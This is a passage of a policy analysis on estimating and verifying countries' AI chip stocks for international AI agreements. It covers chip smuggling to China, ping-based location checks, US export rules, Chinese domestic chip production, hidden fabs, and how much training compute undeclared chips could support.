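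Most of the apparent disagreement between the estimates disappears in the table. Epoch AI's and CNAS's estimates for 2024 differ by about 30,000 chips, which is far less than the uncertainty in either. They differ more in computing power because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s, the generation before the H100, while Epoch AI assumed fewer. In Epoch AI's figures, the average smuggled chip's computing power rose from a little less than one H100e in 2024 to about 1.7 in 2025, because roughly half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

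The 450,000 figure is probably Epoch AI's 466,000, rounded. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for the two years, but that figure is in H100e. Epoch AI built its resale model on the CNAS estimate, so those two aren't fully independent either.

CNAS made one check that didn't depend on known cases. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied that they had about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that this data is patchy and probably unreliable, but the figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

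### What the leak does to the ceiling

For China at the end of 2025, the high value for diverted imports would be 1.6 million H100e, with about a 5 percent chance that the true figure is higher. That is 940,000 more than the median, enough for 188 training runs of 5,000 H100e each. In the invented example of the state with forty data centers, the gap between the high value and the median was 30,000. China might declare some of its smuggled chips, which would take them out of the undeclared stock.

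Concentrated production did not stop chips from leaving the recorded supply chain. One company designed nearly all of these chips, and the United States had restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Hundreds of thousands still reached China because thousands of companies can buy servers that contain them.

Concentration helped outsiders estimate a range for how many chips were smuggled. Because nearly all the chips were Nvidia's, investigators could ask one company how many it had shipped and what its own checks had found. Nvidia's total sales also set an upper limit on how many of its chips could have been smuggled. But Epoch AI's range relies mostly on indictments and journalism, and production figures had little effect on it.

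Other outside records can narrow the range or at least show where to look. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on AI servers, it would buy roughly 200,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases. This estimate can't simply be added to the other cases, since they may include some of the same chips.

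Verifiers can also compare chip shipments with the data center capacity at their destination. Grunewald notes that the servers in the Supermicro case, which a Bangkok company reportedly received, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A verifier with the invoice and a list of Thai data centers could have seen that something was wrong without entering a building.

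*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted chips. The Chinese records help because selling these chips breaks American law, not Chinese law, so buyers and sellers in China have had little reason to hide them from their own authorities.

This limits how well the present estimates would apply to an AI agreement. Today's smugglers advertise because they need customers, and China publishes customs figures that can be used to detect some of them. A government secretly stockpiling chips in breach of a treaty would buy directly and could stop publishing the customs figures. Epoch AI acknowledges that journalists find it harder to trace chips that end users import themselves. The remaining outside checks would be on the sellers' side, such as invoices, export records and the capacity of the places where the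 chips were supposed to go.

### How a chip can prove where it is not

A verifier could check a chip's location by contacting the chip instead of following the paperwork. In a delay-based check, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

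Suppose the records place a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 2 milliseconds. The signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It therefore can't be in China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far from the trusted server, because network congestion can delay the signal, and so can an owner who wants to hide the chip's location. The check can only prove that a chip is nearby, since no signal can travel faster than light.

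This is very useful for setting a supply ceiling. If Nvidia has sold 100,000 chips with this feature to Malaysian buyers, and 97,000 of them respond promptly from Malaysia, then at most 3,000 can be in China. Those 3,000 include any that are broken or unplugged. A verifier would no longer need to guess what share of smuggling is detected, a guess that accounts for most of the width of Epoch AI's diversion estimate.

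CSET's researchers compared ping-based checks with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and inferring location from the networks a chip connects to. They wanted a check to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. CSET recommends a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

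Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter, and he says ping-based checks have serious limitations. A few of these limitations matter particularly for counting undeclared chips.

- **Chips in storage don't answer.** Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that delay-based checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Nvidia says that warehouses are where it found the rest of Megaspeed's chips, so a ping would probably have missed them too. Avellar suggests using the delay check first and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong.
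- **The reply has to come from the right chip.** Current designs rely on a secret key stored in each chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to the chip might extract the key. They propose recognizing each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. A state that was cheating on an agreement would have physical access to every chip it hid, along with far more resources than a smuggler.
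- **A silent chip could be anywhere.** The verifier learns that it has stopped answering, but not whether it has failed or crossed a border. To know which chips should be answering at all, the verifier also needs a register of owners. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the check with a central registry for this reason, and finds that a software version would be feasible and relatively cheap.

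As a simpler addition to existing records, CNAS suggests that BIS require sellers to notify it whenever a controlled chip is exported, is re-exported or changes owner. This would record transfers by honest resellers who currently have no duty to report them, and a dishonest reseller would have to lie to the government instead of just keeping quiet.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks by law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported or changes hands abroad. The mechanism would help reveal whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

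Commerce would choose which mechanisms qualify under the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and ping-based signals as options. If Commerce settled for company statements, it would get another paper record of the kind that failed with Megaspeed. Rehman, who has no legal background, notices that the text describes inspections as "periodic", which doesn't require them to be unannounced.

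The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing.

The act is not yet law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures on chips and China to the annual defense bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Two days later, McGuire wrote that Congress would likely pass three such measures by the end of the year.

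Even if it passes in December, the requirement might not take effect until late 2027. It would do little about chips already in China by then, since their owners have no reason to install the software.

### Chips that are where the records put them

A location check would find nothing wrong with a rented chip. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. The chips were recorded and could have passed a location check while a customer in another country used them.

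Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies use abroad. If the two figures are for about the same date and the smuggled amount is near Epoch AI's median estimate, which excludes rented chips, then the rented amount is roughly 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, about the same as the smuggled amount.

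An agreement that counted chips only by territory would include these chips in Malaysia's total, although China could use them for a prohibited training run. But a verifier has a better chance of checking them than of finding smuggled ones, because the owner knows which customer is using them and the host country can let inspectors in without China's permission.

A BIS rule in effect since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. It requires a US license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of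 operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100e.

That threshold is low, since 750 H100e at the same utilization as before would take 600 days to do the training run that 5,000 could finish in 90. BIS also adds up linked data centers that work as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit just by spreading its rentals over connected sites. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

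The rule also covers physical diversion. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if the required reports are filed, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

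License applications and monthly reports should give Washington a much better picture of who uses chips in Southeast Asia, but they won't by themselves inform an international verifier or China. The rule may also push some Chinese companies from renting chips to buying smuggled ones, as Epoch AI thinks the H20 restriction did in 2025. Smuggled chips would be harder for a verifier to trace than chips in a rented data center.

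## What happens to the ceiling when a state makes its own AI chips?

Outsiders have fewer ways to check domestic chip production than imports. Even the Nvidia chips smuggled into China appear in foreign companies' sales records. But if Huawei orders a processor from a Chinese fab and pairs it with Chinese memory, all the records of that chip belong to companies that answer to the Chinese government.

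ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers have supplied about 904,000 H100e in total, with a 90 percent interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million, which is narrower than the one for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk trusts this figure more than its figures for smuggling and rentals because it can draw on company reports, and designers that go public may soon reveal more in their prospectuses. But a government that wanted to hide chips could stop such disclosures. The total also counts many chips as homegrown even though their dies and memory came from abroad.

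### The Chinese supply chain

| Step | Main Chinese companies | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, then Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu | Huawei's Ascend chips make up about 78 percent of ChinaTalk's total |
| Processor dies | SMIC, with some lines of Huawei's own | 7 nanometer class, without EUV machines |
| HBM | CXMT and the smaller XMC | Production is only starting to grow |
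| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Decades of experience, though less with the largest AI chips |

Because export controls keep EUV machines out of China, SMIC prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light. It has to expose some layers several times to get lines fine enough for a 7 nanometer process, and each extra pass takes time and can add defects. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites reports that only 5 to 20 percent of Ascend chips work, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell. Given the range for Ascend, a verifier who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had processed could still be wrong about the number of working chips by a factor of four.

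The smaller designers depend on the same plants as Huawei. Cambricon aims to deliver about 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that low yields at SMIC and scarce HBM could keep it from reaching that target. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) forecasts that competition for SMIC's 7 nanometer capacity will limit Cambricon's growth.

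### How many chips will China make in 2026?

In October 2025, IFP estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips (B300e), compared with 6.89 million B300e for American designers. Feith (2026) repeated these figures to a US Senate committee in June, in *AI and the American Dream*.

IFP gives the American total in both units, 6.89 million B300e and 26.1 million H100e, so one B300e is 26.1 ÷ 6.89 = 3.79 H100e. Huawei's range is therefore 235,000 to 606,000 H100e. The factor is higher than the roughly 2.5 used earlier for a Blackwell chip because IFP rates the B300 on four-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. The higher factor doesn't distort Huawei's figures, because IFP divided by the B300's rating to get them and the conversion multiplies by it again. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, is 0.2 B300e, or 0.76 H100e.

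| Estimate for 2026 | Covers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, low | Huawei | 235,000 |
| IFP, high | Huawei | 606,000 |
| IFP, average of the two plus half again for other designers | China | 630,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei | 880,000 |
| IFP | American designers | 26,100,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate is the newest, and it is 45 percent above the top of IFP's range for Huawei. It assumes 1.5 million Ascend chips, the number Huawei expected, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. More than two-thirds of them are versions of the new Ascend 950, each equal to about 0.5 H100e.

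The record for 2025 gives little reason to trust the low estimates. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. To show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even on extreme assumptions, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* doubled the highest public estimate to 800,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did produce 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, though some were probably the 910B, an older and weaker model.

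A verifier needs to know how many chips Huawei makes in absolute terms, but analysts made most of these estimates for the debate over export controls, where the important comparison is between China and the United States. Even in Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei makes less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Yet IFP's low figure is 47 times the 5,000 H100e in the training run worked out earlier, and Epoch AI's estimate is 645,000 H100e higher than IFP's. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches 6 percent of Nvidia's output, or about 1.4 million H100e if Nvidia ships the expected 23 million. A cautious verifier would have to include roughly that many in the ceiling for a single year and a single designer.

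In practice, Huawei's chips perform worse than these paper ratings. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. A ceiling should still use the paper rating, because the software may improve after the verifier's count.

### A count based on memory

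Memory sets a tighter limit than SMIC's wafers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identify high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. McGuire reports an estimate from their firm, SemiAnalysis, that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so there would have been enough dies for up to 750,000 chips.

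The same method gives a figure for the chips that Chinese memory could support in 2026:

1. SemiAnalysis projects that CXMT will make 2.2 million HBM stacks, according to IFP.
2. A 910C takes eight stacks, so 2.2 million are enough for 275,000 chips. IFP stops here.
3. Some chips fail during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent survive, which leaves 220,000.
4. At 0.76 H100e each, they add up to about 167,000 H100e.

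The answer changes if Huawei puts the stacks in a different chip. The Ascend 950DT uses only four stacks, so the same memory would supply 440,000 chips after packaging losses, or about 222,000 H100e. A verifier who knew CXMT's exact output but not which chip the stacks went into could still be wrong by a third.

Timing matters much more. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast capacity at the end of that year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to a finished chip. Together, these assumptions lower its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese HBM from 960,000 chips to about 240,000, a difference of over 360,000 H100e in computing power. CXMT's monthly production records would settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

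Sources disagree on whether Chinese HBM exists in quantity. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. Tom's Hardware had earlier described Huawei's HBM as a joint development with CXMT. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips may be too high, or the chips' memory may have come from somewhere else.

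Huawei has also found a way to build AI chips without HBM. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR probably uses memory closer to the low-power kind found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. That memory is slower, so Huawei sells the chip for the stage of running a model that needs the most arithmetic and the least memory traffic. The 750,000 planned for 2026 account for half of Huawei's chips and about 43 percent of their computing power. A ceiling based on HBM alone would not count any 950PRs. The superintelligence treaty proposal suggests that fab inspectors look for large HBM capacity as one sign of an AI chip, but the 950PR wouldn't have it.

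### Foreign parts inside Chinese chips

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made Ascend dies for Huawei that it should not have made. IFP counts 2.9 million of them, enough for the equivalent of 290,000 B300s or 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo.

That is more than the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese designers combined. ChinaTalk's figure includes 600,000 of the single-die 910B and 650,000 of the two-die 910C, which together contain 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have supplied Huawei with all of those dies and another million, before subtracting dies that failed. IFP wrote in October 2025 that every known teardown, in which an engineer opens a chip to see who made its parts, had found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. IFP thought China might not yet have made any Huawei AI chips in volume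 by itself.

A verifier who added TSMC's sales to Sophgo to Huawei's reported shipments would count the same chips twice, and one who credited all of Huawei's 2025 output to SMIC would overestimate what SMIC can produce once the foreign dies run out. Huawei's production plans also mix the two sources. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including dies Huawei already had in stock. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make chips equivalent to 160,000 B300e, the top of IFP's range. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports a plan for about 600,000 finished 910Cs.

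Memory has the same problem. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates how much of this stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

- It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- Huawei then made about 300,000 of the 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C, with eight. Allowing for packaging losses, they used up 7.6 million stacks.
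- The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

This figure is also a small difference between large numbers. If Huawei had received 90 percent of the stockpile instead of 80 percent, it would have had enough for 410,000 chips, and the extra 130,000 would equal about 100,000 H100e.

Epoch AI raises its figure from 280,000 to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM went into some of the 2025 chips, so less of the stockpile was used. It infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative. Samsung's sales records could at least show how much memory those distributors bought.

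A state could leave stored parts out of its declaration without lying, because they are not yet AI chips. It could then assemble them after the inspectors had accepted its count. An agreement would have to cover loose dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips, and the ceiling would have to include whatever the state could build from those parts.

### What foreign suppliers can still see

Chinese fabs still depend on foreign machines. IFP reported in October 2025 that ASML could sell most Chinese buyers the NXT:1980, a DUV machine good enough to make 7 nanometer dies. Feith told the Senate that China still buys enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers, along with components and servicing. These suppliers know what they sold and where they delivered it. Orders for spare parts can also show which machines are in heavy use.

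Such records can give early warning. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond one die directly on top of another, which Huawei needs for its plan to stack processor dies. Epoch AI notes that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, years before the first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Chinese makers of flash memory use the same kind of bonding, so AI chips may not be the reason for the rise. Another important supplier, EV Group, is privately owned and publishes no accounts, though it could show them to a verifier.

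Satellites can help find fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for the construction of new ones, and using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. But a working fab looks the same from above whatever it makes, so images can't show how much of SMIC's output is AI chips rather than, say, Huawei's phone processors. Teardowns show who made a chip but not how many exist. They also require getting hold of a chip, which outsiders couldn't do if a state sent its whole secret output to a secret data center.

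Outsiders will learn less from tool records as Chinese toolmakers replace foreign ones. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC relies on. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives the target as five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML, though Chinese companies are already strong in tools that etch and coat wafers.

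The new machines still contain foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* finding that Huawei is funding and coordinating the effort, and that SMIC and Huawei are testing a machine with lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is accurate, a verifier could count Chinese machines by counting lenses, but only after finding out how the lenses reached China.

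Chinese EUV machines are much further off. A Shanghai start-up has shown a 15-watt EUV light source that it says uses 90 percent Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production. James says the Chinese EUV prototype has yet to produce a chip, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, broadly agrees. Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026). Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

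Chinese-made DUV machines matter more for verification than EUV machines. EUV would let SMIC make denser chips, but SMIC can already make AI chips without it, and ASML would have no deliveries to report for a fab that used only Chinese DUV machines. IFP wants the United States and its allies to stop selling immersion DUV machines to China. That would slow Chinese chip production, but ASML would also have no new deliveries of those machines to record.

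### A count that needs China's consent

China's chip industry is at least as concentrated as the foreign one. Nearly all the dies come from SMIC and Huawei's lines, and nearly all the HBM comes from two companies. The scarcest part limits the number of finished chips in China just as it does in Taiwan, so a ceiling still exists. A verifier with inspectors in a few Chinese plants could replace most of the estimates above with counts.

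But China would have to let them in, whereas it has no say over the records of TSMC or Nvidia. For chips that China makes itself, the best information about the ceiling depends on China's consent, as data center visits do, and China could withdraw its consent to both on the same day.

The records would also be less trustworthy than those of independent foreign suppliers, because SMIC, CXMT and Huawei are all subject to one government, which could tell them what to write. A verifier would therefore need to watch the production lines as well as read the records. Scher and Thiergart say this would involve resident inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, which they think could be ready in under a year.

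The audits would have to include unfinished chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the packaged chip, compared with around three months for similar chips at TSMC. At the output rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, nearly 600,000 H100e would be in production at any time, and an inspector who counted only finished chips on the first day would miss all of them.

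Without access, the error in outside estimates will grow as the industry does. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Even if outsiders knew that output to within 5 percent, which is much better than they manage today, they would still be unsure of 600,000 to 900,000 H100e from that year alone.

China would face a similar problem. IFP notes that TSMC now makes Blackwell chips in Arizona as well as in Taiwan. China would need Washington's permission to send an inspector to the Arizona plant.

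### Could a state hide a fab?

Even if China opened every fab it declared, a verifier would have to consider that it might have an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain covertly, and that international rules with protection for whistleblowers might be enough to detect one. Many people would have to keep the secret. A fab needs hundreds of skilled people, along with a large clean building, steady power and specialized chemicals. Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst quoted by Stanciuc, says that even the Chinese DUV project needs thousands of vendors and customers to coordinate.

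Some fabs have nonetheless stayed out of public view for a time. Feith refers to "dozens of fabs reportedly producing restricted chips for Huawei", and says the Commerce Department has reportedly used unpublished letters to restrict dealings with one Chinese fab. He doesn't list the fabs or give their output, and "restricted chips" may cover far more than AI processors. The letters suggest that American officials can find out about a fab without Beijing's help, but they can't show how many fabs the officials have missed.

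A secret fab would not have to be large. Ten thousand Ascend 950s would provide about 5,000 H100e. Each Ascend has two dies, so if 20 percent of the chips are lost in packaging, the fab would need 25,000 good dies. At about 400 square millimeters per die, a standard wafer has room for about 140. If one in eight works, which is the middle of the yield range that IFP cites, the fab would need around 1,400 wafers, while a big fab processes tens of thousands a month.

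A hidden line would not need many lithography machines either. If one immersion machine makes 100 exposures an hour for 6,000 hours a year, a conservative assumption, and each wafer needs 40 exposures, the machine could handle 15,000 wafers a year, more than ten times the number required. Five new Chinese machines a year are very few for an industry that hopes to replace ASML, but one could be enough for a hidden line if it can print 7 nanometer patterns reliably. IFP described the Chinese prototype as a 28 nanometer machine, and ASML took 15 years to get from its first immersion machines to the ones TSMC used for 7 nanometer chips.

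A state in a hurry could move a few of the ASML machines it already has to a plant that officially makes ordinary chips, and service them with its own engineers. ASML would know that it had sold the machines, but might not know where they were. The fab would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the 50,000 stacks for ten thousand 950DTs would be little more than 2 percent of CXMT's projected output, and the 950PR needs no HBM.

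A completely secret supply chain making hundreds of thousands of chips a year is currently implausible. A small secret line is plausible enough that the ceiling should allow for it. But a government that controls SMIC could more easily run the 1,400 wafers through a known fab and record them as phone processors. Satellites and tool invoices would not reveal this, but an inspector on the production line could, because AI chip dies are much larger than phone dies.

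## Could the chips left under the ceiling support a serious violation?

How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Suppose the violation is a training run of 10^26 operations. At the 40 percent of top speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

which is about 2.9 million chip-days. A state could finish it in 100 days with 29,000 H100s. The invented state with forty declared data centers could have been hiding up to 100,000 H100e, enough for three such runs at once, or for one run in 29 days.

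The number of chips needed for a violation is proportional to the limit on training compute. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, current law includes the EU AI Act, which requires safety evaluations for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, which covers developers who train above 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds for outright bans in four proposed agreements. The lowest is 10^24, in the superintelligence treaty proposal, and two of the four use 10^27.

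| Limit on a training run | Who uses it | H100e to reach it in 100 days | H100e to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Lowest proposed ban | 290 | 80 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2,900 | 790 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 29,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 | Highest proposed bans | 290,000 | 79,000 |

A ceiling of 100,000 H100e is hundreds of times too high to enforce the ban with the lowest compute threshold. It comes much closer to enforcing the one with the highest, because a run of 10^27 operations would occupy the whole hidden stock for more than nine months.

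These figures assume sixteen-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so a developer who trains in eight-bit needs only about 14,500 chips for the 10^26-operation run.

### What the models of 2026 needed

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took under 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic disclosed this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer's response to an OpenAI proposal that AI companies use a common measure to pace their progress.

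According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models were trained with well under 10^26 operations and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that governments regulate large developers' models trained with 10^25 operations or more.

So 29,000 hidden H100s could train more than a second-rate model, since in 100 days they could perform as many operations as most of the year's Claude models took to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. backslashN calls the news really bad for proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute.

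That reaction is mostly right, but a secret project would need Anthropic's training methods as well as its operation count. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a state without its methods would need more chips to train an equally good model.

The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 operations to train without contradicting the statement. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate of about 10^27 for Mythos, assuming 200,000 H100s ran for three months on eight-bit numbers. If that is right, the state with 100,000 hidden H100e would need about five months to match it. But McCandlish says estimates of this kind have tended to be too high.

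### The rest of the project

A competitive AI project needs chips for more than its final training run. Its researchers need them beforehand to test ideas, and the trained model is useful only if someone has chips to run it.

Some of the experiments have to be large. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail at larger scale, so a team has to retest the promising ones with more chips. But it also cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. A state could do work on that scale almost anywhere.

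Rahman writes that the compute developers spend running a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that could be between 290,000 and 29 million chip-days.

The largest AI companies show how big an open project can get. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, estimates that OpenAI's research, training and services took up 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Out of the earlier world total of 20.2 million H100e, that is 2 to 3 million, or somewhat less because some of those chips were not yet running. This is about a hundred times the 29,000 in the calculation, but a secret project could do without much of that compute because it would not serve the public.

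Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much compute a secret project would need beyond its final training run. If experiments and internal use take four times as much compute as that run, the whole project needs 14.5 million chip-days, or about 40,000 H100e for a year. That is an obstacle for a state hiding 10,000 chips, but not for one hiding 100,000. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and similar figures from other companies would help replace the fourfold guess.

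A state could also start from an existing model and so skip pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, which takes a great deal of compute. Later training can then improve the model a lot. Radar Digital gives an example from Kaplan's data: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

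The superintelligence treaty proposal therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Twenty-nine H100s could reach that limit in 100 days, and no estimate of a country's chip stock will be accurate to 29 chips. Scher and Thiergart add that if a dangerous model is already widely available, a verifier may also have to monitor the running of models, some of which can run on a laptop. A supply ceiling helps most when creating a dangerous model still requires a new, large pretraining run.

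### A guess at what would escape

The ceiling limits what a state could hide before anyone starts looking. Aaron Scher, first author on the superintelligence treaty proposal, has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would remain hidden if governments carried out the proposal, with inspections, chip tracking and intelligence work. He says that nobody knows.

The hidden chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations at the low end and six days at the high end. That range runs from a slow, risky project to a very fast one, so we can't tell from it whether verification would work.

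Even the low end, 10,000 H100e, would be enough to break the proposal's own limit, because it can perform 10^24 operations in three days. Scher thinks the hidden chips would probably be too few to be a major concern, though he finds that hard to predict. Both can be true because the limit is far below what he expects superintelligence to require. That gap is a safety margin, and the hidden chips would use up part of it.

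He also expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, if inspectors track every new chip. But he knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

### How small a data center can satellites find?

Hidden chips are easiest to find when they are all in one place. Google's data center in Omaha holds an estimated 199,000 H100e and has 237 megawatts of power for them, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026). At the same ratio, 29,000 H100e would need about 35 megawatts.

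Data centers give themselves away mainly by their cooling equipment, along with backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the clues fade as a site gets smaller:

| H100e at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
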